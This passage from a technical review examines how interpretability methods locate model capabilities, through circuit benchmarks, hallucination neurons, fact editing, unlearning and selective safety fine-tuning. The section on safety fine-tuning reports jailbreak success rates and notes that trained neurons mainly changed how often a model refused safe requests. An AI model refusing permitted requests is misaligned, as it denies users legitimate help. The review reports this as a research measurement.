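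Damaging the located components should leave performance on unrelated tasks mostly intact. If it doesn't, the model may have lost something that every task needs. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, used integrated gradients to choose ten components of Llama-3.2-1B for the task of identifying indirect objects, then added noise to them. Accuracy on the task fell by 25 percentage points, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 11.1 to 90.8, and the average score on 24 other kinds of task fell from 50% to 3%.

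The unrelated tasks should use the same answer format as the task under study. Suppose a mathematics test accepts only a number on the last line, and removing five heads makes the model stop writing that line. The score falls to zero even if the model's working is still correct. A general-knowledge test scored by the likelihood of each answer option would not detect this, because the model doesn't have to write anything. On a reading test with the same answer format as the mathematics test, the score would also fall, which would show that the model had lost the format and not the mathematics.

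The set should also be enough for the task when the researcher ablates everything else. This test guards against mistaking one necessary step for the whole mechanism. For example, removing the heads that copy the right name to the output harms indirect-object identification, but those heads can't work out alone which name to copy. A set can fail this test even when the score for each component is accurate, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own corrected estimates. If a set passes, other sets may pass too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

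Finally, the result should hold on new data for the same capability. A ranking can pick out components that respond to the names, wording or layout of the prompts used to compute it. Testing on new examples from the same template rules out only dependence on particular prompts, while testing on a different dataset also rules out dependence on the template. Researchers can test the same set of components on the new data, or repeat the search there and see whether it finds the same ones. If many other components would have worked equally well, the original set can pass the first test even though the repeated search finds different components.

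### How gradient scores compare on a common benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues applies the sufficiency test and the new-data test to many methods in the same way. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. Researchers use public examples to find circuits, and the organisers score those circuits on hidden examples. For indirect objects, the hidden examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

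Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. The organisers replace everything outside a circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and measure its faithfulness, *f*. They then combine the results over *k*, the proportion of edges in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that more strongly favour the right answer. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against that answer. CMD, the circuit–model distance, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. If faithfulness were 1.5 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5.

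These are averages over the benchmark's 11 combinations of model and task:

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.72 | – |
| Similarity between representations | 0.61 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, blending the activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |

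Circuits chosen by gradient scores for edges clearly outperform random circuits. Those chosen by scores for whole components do much worse, partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit of a given size can include few components. The similarity method, information flow routes, keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. Of the benchmark's methods, it is the closest to a representation-change score, and it did worse than random edges in three of the 11 combinations.

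Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average. Its advantage over plain EAP is large on CPR. On CMD, the advantage depends on one task and model, indirect objects in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP scored 0.15. Without that result, plain EAP would be slightly ahead.

Small differences in CMD are also a poor guide to how methods compare on small circuits, because most of the area under the curve comes from large ones. A method whose circuits had zero faithfulness up to 1% of the edges and perfect faithfulness from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, close to the best results in the benchmark. A researcher looking for a compact circuit should therefore compare methods by their faithfulness at the size needed.

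#### Exact patching and the shared task

Measuring each edge's effect by real patching did not always give the best circuits. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, the researchers measured how often a true edge ranked above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. Real patching scored 0.28 and EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81. Real patching was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that real patching ignores interactions between edges.

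Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. Another resampled the training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It then reserved a share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores, and replaced greedy selection with an optimisation program. The table gives CMD and then CPR:

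| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02, 2.30 | 0.49, 1.21 | 0.36, 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blending the inputs | 0.03, 1.85 | 0.02, 1.63 | 0.08, 1.16 |
| Averaged scores | 0.03, 2.43 | 0.02, 1.88 | 0.04, 1.19 |
| Filtered edges | 0.02, 1.89 | 0.01, 1.71 | 0.08, 1.04 |

Averaging did best on CPR, but its team submitted results only for these two small models. Filtering edges did well on CMD in most of the combinations its team entered, but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B (0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG). Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

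Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, added relevance patching to the comparison for Llama-3.1-8B. It tied with plain EAP at an average CMD of 0.08, ahead of EAP-IG with blended inputs at 0.10, although they call relevance patching the best attribution method on the benchmark. It also had a small advantage because they reported the best of its several variants.

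MIB favours methods that find circuits with the same kind of ablation it uses to score them. EAP averaged 0.19 on CMD when it used mean values in place of activations from the contrasting prompt. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) argues that such controlled tasks reveal little about how frontier models reason. MIB tests sufficiency more directly than specificity, since it doesn't check whether a circuit for arithmetic also serves other tasks.

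### Hallucination neurons

The same neurons can give very different results on different tests, as a follow-up to one well-known claim shows. In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a tiny set of MLP neurons predicts and influences hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026).

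They used questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web questions). The model answered each question ten times. They labelled a question faithful if all ten answers were right and hallucinated if all were wrong, and discarded the rest. They then measured how much each of the model's 348,160 neurons contributed to its layer's output, and trained a logistic regression to predict the label from these contributions. A penalty set most coefficients to zero, and the neurons with nonzero coefficients were the supposed hallucination neurons.

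The search selected only four to nine neurons per dataset in Gemma, and these neurons predicted hallucination. The regression scored a randomly chosen hallucinated example above a randomly chosen faithful one 81% of the time on TriviaQA, 97% on BioASQ and 63% on NQ-Open.

Switching the neurons off had much less impressive results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with random neurons drawn from the same layers as the selected ones:

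| Model and dataset | Intact | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues interpret this as a statistically significant causal effect beyond the random control. But their significance test compares the model with the selected neurons switched off to the intact model. In Gemma, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions in 500. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the selected ones, but in the opposite direction.

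The small drop in accuracy is also the opposite of what removing neurons that cause hallucination should produce. The regression keeps neurons with coefficients of either sign, so some of the selected neurons may indicate a correct answer. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that general damage to the model could also explain the drop, since they did not test other abilities.

The tests gave the least support to the claim that these particular neurons are special. Across the three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of regression tends to keep one and drop the other almost arbitrarily. As a result, when the researchers resampled the training data, the selections overlapped only partly, with an average Jaccard index between 0.45 and 0.69. When they switched to a penalty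 that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed at the top of the ranking.

Searches on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open selected no neuron common to all three datasets, although TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than chance would produce. The regression trained on TriviaQA still worked on the other two datasets, scoring 87% on BioASQ and 72% on NQ-Open. The information that predicts hallucination therefore seems fairly general, and the selected neurons are one of many sets that could have captured it.

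### Choosing where to edit a fact

Another way to test a location is to intervene there and see whether the intervention works better than it does elsewhere. The best-known test of this kind is the study of factual editing by Hase and colleagues.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the token vectors of the subject, such as "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. To edit the fact, they mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. The score for an edit was

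$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.90.

In GPT-J, how strongly causal tracing located a fact at a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer changed the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results explained almost no more.

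ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Scores varied more with other editing methods, but tracing still explained very little. Across all the methods and goals tested, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results barely increased that figure.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing goals, in case tracing was more relevant to those. Tracing hardly helped with erasing a fact either, though knowing where a fact is might matter more for erasing it than for replacing it. It helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a goal that closely resembles the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

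#### Replies to the finding

One reply is that causal tracing never measured where to edit. Hase and colleagues largely accept this, though they credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME's edits work best. On this view, the mistake was to treat a component's importance while the model runs as evidence that the fact is stored there.

A second reply is to locate a different step, the retrieval of the fact. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 method that uses simple classifiers or patching along particular paths to look for the components that retrieve a fact, then fine-tunes only those components. Datta and colleagues chose layers by weight times gradient, which also gave slightly better edits on average than choosing them by a causal method. These replies defend localisation in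 general, but they do not overturn the original result that a high causal-tracing effect is a poor reason to edit a layer.

### Removing knowledge and selective fine-tuning

Unlearning means training a model to lose certain knowledge while keeping the rest. It is a more demanding use of localisation than editing one fact. If a capability has a definite location, updating only that part of the model should remove it with less harm to everything else.

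The most direct control is to update a randomly chosen part of the model of the same size. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes experiments in which this worked just as well as updating the located parameters, and presents the result as a challenge to the idea that forgetting requires changes to particular regions. The located parameters may still have been relevant to the knowledge, because gradient descent can block an answer at many points between the question and the output, just as ROME can rewrite a fact at almost any layer.

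How much other knowledge survives unlearning may depend more on how the model represents it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and three unlearning algorithms throughout and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention. Even a perfect ranking of components would therefore not prevent side effects if both kinds of knowledge use the same directions within those components.

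The right parameters to train can also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the usual procedure of locating a circuit and then updating it, and warns against relying on a fixed location during post-training. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats choosing which parameters to train as a separate decision from locating the capability, one that evidence about location informs but does not settle. It also considers whether the choice should change later in training.

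#### Training only the selected neurons

The results for adding or strengthening a behaviour look better, but the controls are often weaker. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 14 models safer by training only a small set of MLP neurons. In each layer, they recorded every neuron's highest activation on each harmful and harmless prompt and trained a linear classifier on these values to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They kept the neurons with unusually large positive classifier weights, grouped those with similar activations, and trained one shared update for each group.

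In the text-only models, training only about 0.4 million parameters on average reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 44.5% to 1.1%. The neurons and groups found in a base model also worked in versions that others had fine-tuned for particular tasks, where the average success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. This suggests that training the selected neurons is an effective way to change safety behaviour.

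Behrouzi and colleagues report that the method came close to full fine-tuning and outperformed LoRA. But these methods differ in how many parameters they update and how they group them, as well as in which parameters they update. Isolating the effect of location would require training an equal number of random neurons in the same layers with the same grouping. Such a control in *ACTR* showed a clear difference between selected and random neurons only in how often the model refused safe requests.

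Localisation can also guide the choice of training examples rather than the choice of weights to train. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Boosting Large Language Models Capabilities via Attention Heads*, found the attention heads whose activations best predicted which of five broad capabilities a task required, such as mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. They used these links to choose training examples for complex tasks. Accuracy on two general benchmarks was 1 to 1.5 points higher than with LESS, which chooses examples by their gradients. The heads were evidently good indicators of what a task requires, but this does not show that they perform the task.

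### Are capabilities too spread out to locate?

The mixed results of localised interventions are consistent with a broader objection from Fu and colleagues. They argue that ranking components rests on a false assumption, since a component takes part in many capabilities and a capability involves many components. On this view, removing a whole component damages other capabilities that use it and leaves the other parts of the target capability intact.

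Their alternative, SCALPEL, changes directions within weight matrices instead of removing components. To each matrix *W* in the attention and MLP blocks, it adds a low-rank update, as LoRA does:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *A* has only *r* rows, *B* has only *r* columns, and α is a scaling factor. With *r* = 2, the update has no effect on any input vector perpendicular to both rows of *A*. Suppose arithmetic inputs reach a matrix along the direction (1, 0) and grammatical inputs along (0, 1). Zeroing the matrix would affect its output for both, while an update with *r* = 1 and *A* = (1, 0) would change its output only for arithmetic inputs.

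SCALPEL trains these updates to shrink the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers on the target task. Penalties keep the updates small and sparse and limit how much they change the model's activations on ordinary text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the intact model's average score on a broad set of 24 tasks was 50%. The table gives the fall in accuracy on the target task, in percentage points, and then the average score on the 24 tasks afterwards:

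| Target task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | SCALPEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10, 45% | 15, 44% | 20, 49% |
| Common sense | 13, 36% | 3, 42% | 21, 47% |
| Indirect object | 30, 25% | 25, 3% | 43, 49% |
| Moral reasoning | 22, 47% | 6, 46% | 28, 50% |
| Analogies | 5, 46% | 9, 46% | 20, 48% |

SCALPEL removed more of every target ability and did less damage to other abilities. Fu and colleagues also applied it to common-sense questions in six models. Accuracy on those questions fell by 10 to 38 points, while the broad average hardly changed.

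However, the comparison is uneven. For the two gradient methods, the researchers added noise to the highest-ranked components, whereas SCALPEL's updates came from training that explicitly rewarded keeping other text unchanged. SCALPEL's advantage may therefore come from a better way of intervening, not from locating the capability more accurately. The target tests were also small, with 20 to 40 examples each, so a five-point lead is one or two answers.

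The experiment may be evidence against the claim that capabilities are spread too widely to locate. Fu and colleagues state that every method in the comparison modified only the ten components it ranked most important. If that includes SCALPEL, changing ten of the model's 112 weight matrices was enough to produce these results.

The results also do not establish that a capability occupies only two dimensions. Rank-2 updates lowered common-sense accuracy by 21 points, while rank-4 and rank-8 updates lowered it by only 3. But a rank-4 update can represent any rank-2 update, so the difference must come from how training went. A small update can also disable a capability by blocking one necessary step, even if the capability involves many other parts.

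#### The case for sparse parts

Arora and colleagues challenge the idea that capabilities are widely distributed. They found a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for subject–verb agreement, such as continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". They ranked neurons by relevance patching on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs. Setting the neurons outside the circuit to their average activations left the model's preference for the right verb almost unchanged, while ablating the circuit removed nearly all of that preference. The circuit therefore passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity on new sentences, although attention was presumably left intact in both tests.

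They also found that how spread out a capability looks depends on which units they score. When they scored the entries of each MLP block's output vector instead of the neurons inside the block, the circuits needed about 100 times as many units. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, so training can favor using single neurons for particular purposes. The entries of the output vector aren't treated separately in this way. Some evidence that capabilities are distributed may therefore come from scoring the wrong units.

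But a capability that needs few neurons may still share them with other capabilities. One neuron in the circuit, in layer 17, responds to plural nouns in several languages, so it probably helps with much more than choosing English verbs. The five attention heads whose removal sharply lowered mathematics scores in Bair and colleagues' experiments may also serve other capabilities. Subject-verb agreement is also a much narrower ability than common sense or moral reasoning, which may not depend on a comparably small set of neurons.

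A fairer test of the disagreement would train the same low-rank updates, with the same penalties, in three places: the components with the highest gradient scores, random components from the same layers, and the whole model. If the highest-scoring components gave the best balance between removing the target ability and keeping the others, the scores would be useful for choosing where to train, even though other capabilities share those components. If the random components did equally well, the success would be due to the training procedure.
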